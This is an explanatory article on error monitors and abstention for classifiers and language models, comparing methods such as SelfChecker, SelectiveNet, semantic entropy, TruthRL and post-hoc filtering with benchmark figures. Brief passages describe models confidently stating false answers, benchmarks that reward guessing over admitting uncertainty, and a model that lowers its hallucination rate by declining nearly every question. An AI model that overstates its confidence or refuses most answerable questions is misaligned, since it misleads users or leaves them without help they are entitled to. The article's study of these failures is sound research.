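A distance-based score measures how closely an input resembles the training examples. The system can find the nearest training examples, usually by comparing a network's internal features rather than raw pixels. It can also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary road scenes reconstructs similar scenes well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unusual. SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars published in 2020, uses this method and calls for a human when its confidence is too low.

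Searching a large training set for neighbors takes a lot of computation, while an autoencoder must be trained separately but adds little time per image. Both methods can miss ambiguous cases, since an input may closely resemble the training data and still lie between two classes.

SelfOracle caught 77% and 81% of the abnormal cases when tested on two networks that steer cars. On ten combinations of ordinary image classifiers and datasets, however, it caught an average of 10.65% of wrong predictions and raised false alerts on about 5% of correct ones. Xiao and colleagues, who ran both tests, attribute the poor result on classifiers to a design meant for video, in which successive frames change little. The test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so novelty can explain few of the errors.

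### A second model that watches the first

A developer can also train a model to predict when the classifier will fail. A classifier's highest class probability can be high whether its prediction is right or wrong, but the probability it assigns to the *true* class is usually low when it is wrong. The true class of a new input is unknown, so ConfidNet (2019) learns to estimate this probability from labeled training data. It keeps the classifier's feature-extracting layers fixed and trains new layers on top of them to produce the estimate. At prediction time, a low estimate raises an alert. The method requires a second round of training and, according to Xiao and colleagues, adds about a millisecond per image.

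A well-trained classifier makes few errors on its own training data, so ConfidNet has few mistakes to learn from and can fit them too closely. Two methods in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, REG and SELE, train the classifier on half of the data and use its errors on the other half to train a second model. These errors are more realistic, but the classifier learns from only half as many examples. On tasks with more than two classes, REG and SELE had higher error rates on the predictions they kept than any other method tested.

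### A reject decision trained with the classifier

All the signals so far come from a classifier trained to answer every case. SelectiveNet learns to classify and to reject cases at the same time, for a coverage chosen in advance. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam with ten topics where students answer only five questions of their choice. A student who studies the five easiest topics may do better than one who divides the time among all ten.

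The network has a shared body and three output parts. One predicts the class, and another gives a selection score g between 0 and 1. The third, used only in training, also predicts the class. If c is the target coverage and C the average of g, training minimizes

L = α [R + λ max(0, c − C)²] + (1 − α) H

R is the average prediction loss weighted by g, so a case with a score near zero hardly affects it. The squared term penalizes coverage below the target. H is the ordinary loss of the third part over all cases. Without H, training would concentrate on a subset of the examples before the network had learned useful features. Geifman and El-Yaniv set α to 0.5 and λ to 32.

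They compared retained error rates on CIFAR-10 with those of a standard network, which had an error rate of 6.79% on all images.

| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Highest probability | Dropout passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16% | 4.55% | 4.58% |
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | 2.92% |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | 1.08% |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | 0.43% |

When each method keeps 70% of the images, SelectiveNet makes about a quarter fewer errors than a classifier whose predictions are filtered by their highest class probability. In a test set of 10,000 images, that is about 22 errors among the 7,000 images kept, compared with 29.

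Changing the coverage ideally requires retraining the network, but adjusting one trained for a nearby coverage works nearly as well. A network trained for 80% coverage and then adjusted to 90% had an error rate of 2.40%, about the same as one trained for 90%. A network trained for 90% and adjusted to 70% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for one trained for 70%.

SelectiveNet can still miss errors in cases that resemble those it learned to accept. It also separates the classes poorly among the images it rejects, perhaps because training gives those images little weight. As a result, an organization that shows flagged outputs with a warning, instead of withholding them, may be showing worse answers than an ordinary classifier would give.

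### SelfChecker, step by step

SelfChecker, built by Xiao and colleagues, looks for conflict between the inner layers of a single deep network and its final prediction. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into more abstract features. Earlier research had found that a network can reach the right answer in an inner layer and lose it before the last one. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a network with three convolutional layers classifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, although the features in its second and third layers look more like those of a 6.

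Preparation begins once the network has finished training. For every layer and every class, SelfChecker records the layer's activations (its output numbers) on the training images of that class. It then estimates how densely these records fill each region, by placing a small bell curve on each record and adding up the curves. In one dimension, with m records x₁ to xₘ, the density at a point x is

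f(x) = (1/mh) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

where K is the bell curve and h sets its width. The density is high where many training images of the class produced similar activations. To limit the amount of computation, SelfChecker averages the outputs of convolutional layers and ignores neurons that hardly vary.

A new digit image has ten densities in each layer, one for each digit. The digit with the highest density is the layer's inferred class. For the misread 6, the inferred classes in the three layers are 1, 6 and 6.

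Some layers are misleading, so SelfChecker selects which ones vote. For each class the network can predict, it tries every combination of layers on labeled validation images and keeps the one with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of alert precision and the share of errors caught. On FMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, using all the layers of VGG-16 caught 209 of 625 errors with 230 false alarms. Using only the selected layers caught 317 errors with 329 false alarms.

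When the network classifies a new image, SelfChecker looks up the layers selected for the predicted class. If at least half of them indicate a different class, it raises a provisional alarm. When all three layers are used for the misread 6, two indicate a class other than the predicted one, so SelfChecker raises the alarm.

SelfChecker then produces an alternative answer, which Xiao and colleagues call "advice". It has another set of layers for each combination of predicted class and possible true class, also selected on the validation images. Each candidate class's score is the share of its layers that infer it, multiplied by a weight for how common and how recognizable that confusion was. For example, networks often mistake a 1 for a 7 but seldom for a 2, so the candidate 1 gets more weight when the prediction is 7 than when it is 2. The candidate with the highest score becomes the advice.

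SelfChecker also uses the advice to decide whether to raise an alarm. If the advice matches the network's prediction, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. If the first vote found no conflict, SelfChecker repeats the calculation with layers selected for that situation and raises an alarm if the result differs from the prediction. For the 20-layer network ResNet-20 on the clothing pictures, this second step cut false alarms from 323 to 91 and correct alarms only from 402 to 376.

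Across the ten combinations of classifier and dataset, SelfChecker flagged an average of 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. At these rates, if a model were right on 900 of 1,000 cases, SelfChecker would flag about 61 wrong predictions and 18 correct ones. Removing these 79 would leave 921 predictions, about 882 of them correct, which would raise accuracy from 90% to 95.7%. If all 79 alerts were on wrong predictions, accuracy would reach 97.7%.

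The table applies the average rates of all four monitors in the study to the same imagined model. Like SelfChecker, Dissector uses the internal layers, but it trains a small extra classifier on each of several layers.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs alerted | Alerts per 1,000 | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 10.65% | 5.3% | 58 | 90.5% |
| ConfidNet | 54.30% | 4.0% | 90 | 95.0% |
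| Dissector | 60.13% | 7.7% | 130 | 95.4% |
| SelfChecker | 60.56% | 2.04% | 79 | 95.7% |

SelfChecker and Dissector catch almost the same share of errors, so SelfChecker's advantage lies in its fewer false alarms.

The ten combinations differ so much that their averages are only a rough guide to any one model. Three of the ten illustrate the range, with coverage and retained accuracy calculated from the published rates.

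| Classifier and images | Accuracy | Errors caught | False alarms | Coverage | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet, handwritten digits | 99.4% | 62.5% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 84.2% | 6.6% | 67.6% | 92.3% |

Most of SelfChecker's average false-alarm rate comes from the two networks tested on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Without those networks, SelfChecker catches 55% of errors on average, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. At those rates, the imagined model would have 63 alerts, and its predictions without alerts would be 95.2% accurate.

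Xiao and colleagues did not test SelfChecker against the highest class probability, the alternative that requires the least computation. Geifman and El-Yaniv also used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, so their figures allow a rough comparison. At 95% coverage, the highest probability caught 36% of errors with an alert precision of 49%. SelfChecker caught 49% of errors at the same coverage, with a precision of 78%. The two teams trained their networks differently, so this is only weak evidence that the internal layers add information.

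The advised label is much less useful than the alarm. Replacing alerted predictions with it raised accuracy by an average of 0.14 percentage points on the datasets with ten classes and lowered it by about 0.65 points on CIFAR-100. The advised label always differs from the prediction by design, so following it after a false alarm turns a right answer into a wrong one. For the ConvNet classifier on CIFAR-10, the published rates imply about 1,370 alerts in 10,000 images and a net gain of 18 correct answers, so the advised label must have been right on only about 180 of those alerts. An organization would do better to send the alerted cases to a reviewer than to use the advised labels.

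SelfChecker adds about 35 milliseconds per image on average, and more than 60 for the driving networks, which Xiao and colleagues consider too slow for real-time use. It needs access to the network's internal layers, and shallow networks have fewer layers for it to use. It also relies on new inputs resembling the training data. Each layer's inferred class is the one with the highest density, even if the densities for all ten classes are tiny, so the layers could give the same class for an image unlike anything in the training set. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs first.

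*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment*, a 2022 follow-up by Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, presents SelfChecker++, which addresses unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. When an image triggers an alert, a generative network redraws it to look more like the training data, and the classifier's answer for the new image becomes the advice. SelfChecker++ detected 70% of images altered to deceive the classifier. On ordinary test images, it caught 63.10% of errors but raised false alarms on 5.77% of correct predictions. At those rates, the imagined model would have 115 alerts instead of 79 and almost the same retained accuracy, 95.8%.

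### Which signal is best?

Weiss and Tonella compared output scores, dropout, ensembles and Flipout networks, whose weights are probability distributions, on image-classification tasks that included corrupted images. All four approaches generally raised accuracy on the retained images, and none was best in every test. Flipout came last, partly because its networks were less accurate. On CIFAR-10 they classified 69% of all images correctly, 13 points below an ordinary network.

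Ensembles did best overall, but their lead depended on the uncertainty score used. Ensembles using the variation ratio had an average rank of 2.8 among 15 combinations of network type and uncertainty score, ranked by S₁-score on the three tasks that included ensembles. Ensembles using other uncertainty scores had average ranks between 6.1 and 7.6, close to the 6.2 for a single network using the highest probability.

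Even the variation ratio's lead may come partly from its coarse scale. The ratio can take only a limited number of values, so a threshold often cannot exactly match the false-alarm rate that Weiss and Tonella set for every method. On handwritten digits, at the most permissive false-alarm setting, the ensemble retained 95% of images at 98% accuracy with the variation ratio, and 88% at nearly 100% accuracy with mutual information. The extra coverage raises S₁, so the first result ranks higher, but this doesn't show that the variation ratio is better at ranking errors as more uncertain than correct predictions.

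The clearest evidence for ensembles comes from CIFAR-10, where the ensemble and the single network each retained 83% of images. The ensemble classified 94% of its retained images correctly, compared with 89% for the single network. Part of that difference existed before filtering, because the ensemble was more accurate on the full set of images.

The benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues is much broader, testing 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. An ensemble of ten networks that averaged each network's highest probability ranked first at every coverage, but at least nine other methods were always close enough that the difference could have been due to chance. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the leading methods in at least one comparison, so the advantage Geifman and El-Yaniv found on a few datasets did not hold across many.

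The highest class probability from a single network had the second-lowest average error rate. On tasks with more than two classes, Pugnana and colleagues divided the error rate on retained predictions by the error rate from always guessing the most common class. With 70% of predictions retained, this ratio was 0.117 for the ensemble and 0.127 for the single network. On tasks with two classes, the single network did slightly better, with 0.363 against the ensemble's 0.365. So for ordinary errors, a developer gets most of the available benefit from a score the network already produces.

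The order changed for unfamiliar inputs, so a ranking based on familiar test data is a poor guide to how well a signal handles them. Pugnana and colleagues gave the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, all of which a good filter should reject. No method rejected them all on every dataset. The ensemble that averaged highest probabilities accepted 35% of the pictures on average, while an ensemble that used entropy accepted 22%. On one set of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all of the random pictures. Only the entropy ensemble and REG, which had been among the worst at catching ordinary errors, rejected them all.

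The methods also differed in how much they withheld cases from rare classes. They were tested on seven datasets with one rare class each. When they retained 70% of cases, 11 of the 18 methods cut the rare class's share of the retained cases to less than half its original level. Two methods designed for classes of unequal size kept that share almost constant.

### Signals from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to combine the cheap output score with information about novelty. Schmaltz (2026), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, changes the softmax function itself. For class scores z, the new output for class i is

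(2 + q)^(d·zᵢ) / Σ (2 + q)^(d·z_c)

To find q, the system sorts the training examples by their distance from the new input, nearest first. It then counts the examples that come before the first one the model either misclassified or labeled differently from the new input. The value of d is between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the nearest training example gets farther away.

Suppose two classes have raw scores of 2 and 1. Ordinary softmax gives the first class 73% for any input with these scores. If 98 neighbors in a row agree and d is 1, the new function gives it 99%. If d falls to 0.1 with the same neighbors, it gives 61%. When the input is farther away than any example in a held-out set, d is 0 and both classes get 50%.

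Schmaltz tested this on language models that label texts as positive or negative, with a target accuracy of 95%. On movie reviews like those used in training, a standard softmax layer on the Phi-3.5 model kept 84% of texts and the new method kept 68%, both with 99% accuracy on the texts they kept. On social media posts, the softmax layer kept 9%, and only 85% of those were labeled correctly. The new method kept about 1% of the posts and labeled all of them correctly.

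That behavior makes Schmaltz's method a good warning that the data have changed, but someone else must handle nearly all the new cases. On the larger Mixtral model, a rival method with probability distributions in its last layer retained 12% of the posts at 96% accuracy, while Schmaltz's retained 2% at 95%. However, only 79% of the rival method's "negative" labels were right. Schmaltz's method also has to store a vector for every training example and search these vectors for each new input.

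Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, check a classifier's predictions with a separate image-text model, without any training. This model converts pictures and phrases into vectors and places matching ones close together. The simple version of the method measures how close the picture is to the predicted label. These distances are unstable, so the full version retrieves similar captioned pictures from a large collection and averages their caption vectors. It then compares this average with the predicted label and all the other labels.

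The retrieved examples lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) from 0.169 to 0.114 on photographs of pets, and from 0.113 to 0.088 on videos of human actions. The result depends heavily on which collection the examples come from. On pets, the checker scored 0.076 when it retrieved pictures of pets but 0.228 when it retrieved pictures of flowers, which was worse than retrieving nothing.

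A recent method for factory inspection checks for missed defects by comparing two heatmaps of the same image. One marks the areas that support the class the network predicted, and the other marks the areas that activate the network regardless of class. How much the two overlap indicates whether a "no defect" prediction is reliable. On two industrial datasets, a strengthened version of the method flagged every missed defect, but it also flagged sound parts, so its value to a factory depends on how many sound parts inspectors would have to recheck.

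## Should a language model's answers be filtered afterwards, or should it learn to abstain?

A developer can keep a language model from giving doubtful answers by filtering out low-confidence answers afterwards or by training the model to reply "I don't know". The most careful comparison so far favors the filter, at least for small models answering factual questions. The strongest abstention training gets most of its advantage from improving the model's answers, and ordinary training can provide that benefit while leaving the filter's confidence threshold adjustable. Abstention training can still save computation, and one recent method trains the confidence score but keeps the threshold outside the model.

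### Why free text is harder to score

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels as a classifier does. It assigns each token a probability given the text before it, so these probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is. Asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics, a model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It was Paris" and "The Games took place in Paris". Each wording then has a low probability, even if the model almost never names another city. Similarly, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, found that several fine-tuned versions of one model often disagreed about whether an answer should start with a capital letter while agreeing on its content.

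A fluent answer can be false. If a misconception is common in the training text, the model is likely to repeat it and can assign a high probability to every token of the false answer.

Free-text answers are also harder to check than labels, which a program can compare, so researchers usually have another language model judge whether they are right. Zhang and colleagues used the open model gpt-oss-20b as their judge and compared 300 of its judgments with human ones, finding 91% agreement. The judge accepted only one answer that people had not marked correct, but it rejected 25 that they had. Error rates measured this way are therefore probably too high, though the judge was about equally strict with each kind of model in the comparison.

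### Signals for generated text

The signal that takes the least compute is the probability of the answer's own tokens, but whoever builds the filter has to decide how to treat length. Multiplying the probabilities (or adding their logarithms) penalizes long answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging the logarithms removes that penalty. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 60%, and another has four tokens of 80% each. The first answer scores higher by the product, with 60% against 41%, while the second scores higher by the average.

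A developer can also ask the model to write a confidence figure next to its answer. Without special training, this figure may carry almost no information. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* reports that, after ordinary training for accuracy, the stated confidence of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 100% on correct answers and 98% on wrong ones.

In another method, the model is shown its own answer in a second prompt and asked whether that answer is true. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Computing the score takes one extra pass through the model, without generating another full answer.

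Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers to the same question agree in meaning, rather than in wording. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, the model generates ten extra answers with some randomness, and the system groups two answers together only if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It was Paris" belong together, but "Paris" and "somewhere in France" do not, because the second doesn't imply the first. The score is the entropy of the group sizes.

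Suppose seven of the ten answers mean Paris, two mean London and one means Athens. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings score 2.30. If the system compared wordings instead of meanings, ten different ways of writing "Paris" would also score 2.30, as if they completely disagreed.

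Semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers to every question and comparing them. It also can't detect a wrong answer that the model repeats consistently, since ten copies of the same answer have an entropy of 0.

Manchingal and colleagues fine-tune several versions of a model on the same data and find the lowest and highest probability that any version gives each answer. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest for every other. If the versions give Paris between 60% and 85% and London at most 35%, the system answers "Paris". If one version gives London 62%, the system returns both cities. This rule needs no threshold. On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer 73% to 91% of the time, with an accuracy of 89% to 98%. On open questions with a supporting text, it was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than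 competing methods, including semantic entropy, at the same coverage. The method requires training and running several versions of the model.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. It adds almost no computation, but the developer needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong to train it. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on six models. It scored how good each probe's decisions to trust or withhold an answer were relative to perfect decisions, averaged over all levels of risk. On multiple-choice questions, the best probe scored 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the best simpler baseline. The scores were 0.88 and 0.78 on calls to software tools, and 0.78 and 0.77 on summaries of scientific papers. The activations therefore added very little for the summaries, which were the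 longest and least clear-cut outputs.

Zhang and colleagues compared three of these signals across three models and three sets of questions, withholding the same number of answers with each signal. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy. Token probability did especially badly with Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, where only 44% of the withheld answers were wrong. If answers had been withheld at random, about 40% would have been wrong.

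### Asking the model to check itself

Token probability is a weak baseline in that comparison partly because of how it handles length. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested whether self-checking is worth an extra pass through the model once both ways of handling length are available. The test used multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. The model scored each option by its average token likelihood and picked the highest-scoring one. Phalod then asked the same model, in a second prompt, whether its choice was correct.

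The first test was ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, on which Qwen-7B chose the wrong option 39.8% of the time. Keeping the 80% of answers ranked highest by average likelihood lowered the error rate to 36.9%, while keeping the 80% ranked highest by the self-check lowered it to 27.1%. These figures imply that about 91% of the answers withheld using the self-check were wrong, compared with 51% for average likelihood. At an error rate of 10%, the filter could keep 46% of the answers using the self-check, but less than 1% using average likelihood.

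Summed likelihood, which takes no second pass, had an even lower error rate of 23.5% at 80% coverage. Some of that improvement must have come from better answers rather than better filtering, because summed likelihood was also used to choose the answers, and even a perfect filter on the original answers would have left an error rate of at least 24.8% at that coverage. At 50% coverage, the self-check had the lower error rate, at 12.1% compared with 14.8% for summed likelihood.

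TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. At 80% coverage, the self-check lowered Qwen-7B's error rate only from 44.4% to 39.5%, while summed likelihood lowered it to 37.5%. At 50% coverage, the error rate was 35.1% with the self-check and 25.7% with summed likelihood. Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning more easily than a fluent false statement, but notes that the two tests differ in too many ways to prove this.

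The results also varied between models. When the small model TinyLlama checked its own answers on TruthfulQA, it gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Rewording the prompt raised this figure from 55% to 62% for a smaller Qwen model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a reasoning model about the size of Qwen-7B, also did worse with the self-check than with average likelihood on both tests. Developers would have to test self-checking on their own model and task before relying on it.

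### Stopping partway through the reasoning

The filters described so far are applied only to finished answers. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before reaching an answer, and wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones. The stopping rule by Davidov and colleagues saves some of those tokens by ending unpromising attempts early. At every token, a probe estimates the probability that the final answer will be right, given the problem and the text so far. The system stops and abstains if the estimate falls below r, the value of an abstention relative to a correct answer.

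Training the probe is simple because only the final answer has to be graded. Every position in a solution gets the label 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Many solutions begin similarly but end differently, so the probe learns to estimate the chance of success from each point.

If the estimates were exact, this rule would always do at least as well as answering everything or deciding from the problem alone. It could do worse than a single check later in the text if a solution started badly but would have recovered.

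Davidov and colleagues compared the rule with checks before the first token and at one fixed position. Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, solved 16% of the hard OlympiadBench problems. When the rule withheld nine answers out of ten, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative. Phi-3 and a Qwen model solved 87% and 88% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and withholding one answer in ten raised accuracy to 92%. Neither asking the model in advance whether it could solve the problem nor fine-tuning it to abstain helped much.

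Deciding whether to abstain based on the problem alone saves the most computation. The stopping rule saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as this method at an abstention rate of 10%, and 92% to 95% as many at a rate of 90%. A probe trained on the grade-school problems worked almost as well on the olympiad problems as a probe trained on the olympiad problems themselves, which suggests that it had learned more than the style of one test.

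### Training a model to abstain

Whether a model abstains on its own depends on how developers score it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model maximizes its score by always guessing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) observes that most benchmarks reward guessing this way and argues that this reinforces overconfidence during later training. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* cites a similar claim by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who state it in the title of their 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

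One way to teach a model to abstain is to train it on examples of admitting uncertainty. R-Tuning, published in 2024, first has the model answer a set of training questions. It then fine-tunes the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model's original answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. At test time, "unsure" counts as an abstention. The labels are based on the model's answers before fine-tuning, so they can become outdated as fine-tuning changes the model.

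Another remedy is to change the rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. TruthRL (2026) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is positive only if p is above 50%, so the model should abstain below that point. If abstaining earns r instead of 0, the cutoff is (1 + r)/2. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining should therefore raise the cutoff to 75%, and a reward of −0.5 should lower it to 25%.

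This kind of training can damage a model's other abilities. Yang and colleagues measured the damage when they trained models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it. They had each model attempt every problem five times and used the results to label which problems it could solve. Models fine-tuned on the labels alone kept an average of 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained with reinforcement learning kept all of their performance on average. In that method, the model wrote out its reasoning before deciding and was rewarded for the right decision.

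The trained model also made good decisions. Yang and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured decision quality with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two choices. The trained model scored 0.80 before writing any solution, compared with 0.78 for agreement among five finished solutions and 0.75 for semantic entropy. The lead is small, but each of the trained model's decisions took only about 151 tokens, far fewer than writing five solutions.

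### Filtering and training at the same coverage

Zhang and colleagues measure how much of an abstention-trained model's advantage over a filter comes from better answers and how much from better abstention, with both methods at the same coverage. Let r₀ be the error rate of the original model on all questions and c the coverage. The error rate on answered questions is then

r(c) = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

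D is the alert precision, judged by the original model's answers. A measures the improvement in answers, calculated as the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. Filtering doesn't change any answers, so its A is zero.

For every 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the original Qwen2.5-7B would get about 398 wrong. TruthRL and a semantic entropy filter each withhold 273.

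| | Semantic entropy filter | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Removed by abstaining | 237 | 235 |
| Removed by answering better | 0 | 45 |
| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 | 118 |
| Retained error rate | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL makes far fewer errors, but it is no better than the filter at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. The same was true on average across all nine pairings of model and question set. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those that the filter withheld.

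If the advantage lies in answering, a developer could train the model for accuracy alone and add the filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select" (TAPS). The training gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, with no reward for abstaining. They tested TAPS on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with factual questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared it with R-Tuning, TruthRL with three different abstention rewards, and UCPO, which adjusts the incentive to abstain during training. All methods used the same starting models and training questions.

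The table gives average error rates on answered questions, with a probe as the filter. Coverage in each row matches that of the abstention-trained method named there.

| Abstention-trained method | Its own error rate | Filter on the original model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward +0.5 | 28.1% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
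| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.3% | 31.2% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's (averaged over TruthRL's three rewards), 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. Even a filter on the original model did better than R-Tuning and UCPO, so a developer would have gained nothing from training the model to abstain with either method.

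The result against TruthRL is much closer. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, including all nine on Qwen3-8B, where its average error rate was 5 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models it won 8 of 18, and its average error rate was 0.3 points higher. The comparisons overlap, since they use three versions of TruthRL on the same nine pairings. In these tests, then, TAPS roughly matched TruthRL on two models and beat it on one. TAPS may suit reasoning models better, since Qwen3-8B is the only reasoning model of the three, but one model is too little evidence to establish that.

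The choice of filter also matters. Accuracy training often weakened the model's own confidence signals, particularly in Llama, and TAPS was only 0.17 points ahead of TruthRL with semantic entropy as the filter. The probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues retrained it on the new model's activations. A developer who wants the full benefit therefore needs labeled answers from the new model.

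The case for filtering is stronger when it comes to controlling how often the model answers. TruthRL's three abstention rewards should have produced confidence cutoffs of 75%, 50% and 25%. Yet in eight of the nine pairings of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, lowering the reward for abstaining from +0.5 to −0.5 should have made the model answer more questions, but it answered fewer, 38% instead of 46%.

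Another test on Qwen2.5-7B varied the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0. At −1, where an abstention was penalized as much as an error, the model answered almost everything. At −0.9 its coverage dropped abruptly, although it should have abstained only when an answer had less than a 5% chance of being right. Raising the reward further changed coverage little. One likely reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question. Once the model abstains in all of them, every attempt gets the same reward, so the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

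A filter added to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it can't recover answers the model never gave. When Zhang and colleagues used a probe to filter answers from Qwen3-8B trained with TruthRL, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage but usually did worse near the coverage of TruthRL alone.

### Training the confidence score instead

Developers can also train a model to rank its answers by confidence and use a separate threshold to decide when to abstain. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* does this with a method called RLSR, in which the model writes an answer and a confidence score. Training pools 1,536 answers and gives each the weight that its confidence rank would have in the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), so the most confident answers count most. The reward is that weight if the answer is correct and the negative of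 that weight if it is wrong.

The trained Qwen model stated an average confidence of 89% on correct answers and 52% on wrong ones, compared with a gap of only two points after ordinary training. On questions like those in its training, 66% of its most confident tenth of answers were correct, compared with 46% for both the untrained model and the model trained only for accuracy. On other kinds of question, 62% were correct, only three points above the untrained model, so most of the gain depended on familiar questions. A rival method that rewards accurate probabilities was better calibrated on the familiar questions but ranked its answers less well, with 54% of its most confident tenth correct.

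These models were far from practical use in a test on medical exam questions. They answered 57% to 59% of all questions correctly, and the target was 75% on the answers kept. RLSR reached 78.9% (30 of 38 correct, with a 95% interval of about 64% to 89%), but it kept answers to only 3% of the questions. The rival method missed the target, with 13 of 18 correct. With so few answers, the difference is weak evidence that RLSR is more reliable.

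### Choosing between them

For a developer who can collect labeled answers, training the model for accuracy and then filtering its answers is the better default. The same model can then serve a medical service with a strict threshold and a quiz application with a looser one, and the developer can replace the filter without retraining the model. Training the model to abstain is more attractive when computation is scarce, because filtering usually requires generating a full answer that may then be discarded. It also needs no separate component, which helps when the model runs on a device with little memory.

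These conclusions come from tests of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions with short factual answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test larger models, answers based on retrieved documents, or tasks where a model acts over many steps. In tasks with many steps, a single confidence score at the end may come too late, since the model could already have acted on a mistake.

### How often frontier models abstain

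The leading models differ widely in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and answers 79% of questions correctly, so it gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered. Roughly 13% of the questions it answers are wrong.

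Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining or partly answering, among those it does not answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2's figures imply a rate of about 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%. If a model with that rate answered half of all questions correctly, it would get 2% wrong and decline or partly answer the other 48%.

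The small model LFM3-1.7B comes third on this measure, at 8%, but a model can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In the net score, one extra correct answer cancels one extra error, a trade-off few hospitals would accept.

Scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored just above 0, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. The current version is harder because it leaves out questions that most models had come to answer correctly. On an earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 with 67% correct, which implies about 24% wrong and 9% unanswered. That model's successor made half as many errors and left about the same share unanswered, so the improvement seems to come from more correct answers rather than more abstention, although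 the two editions may have used different questions.

How often a model abstains can also change between versions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly lower net score. A company relying on the model's own abstentions would have seen its error rate change with the update, while one with its own filter could have reset the threshold.

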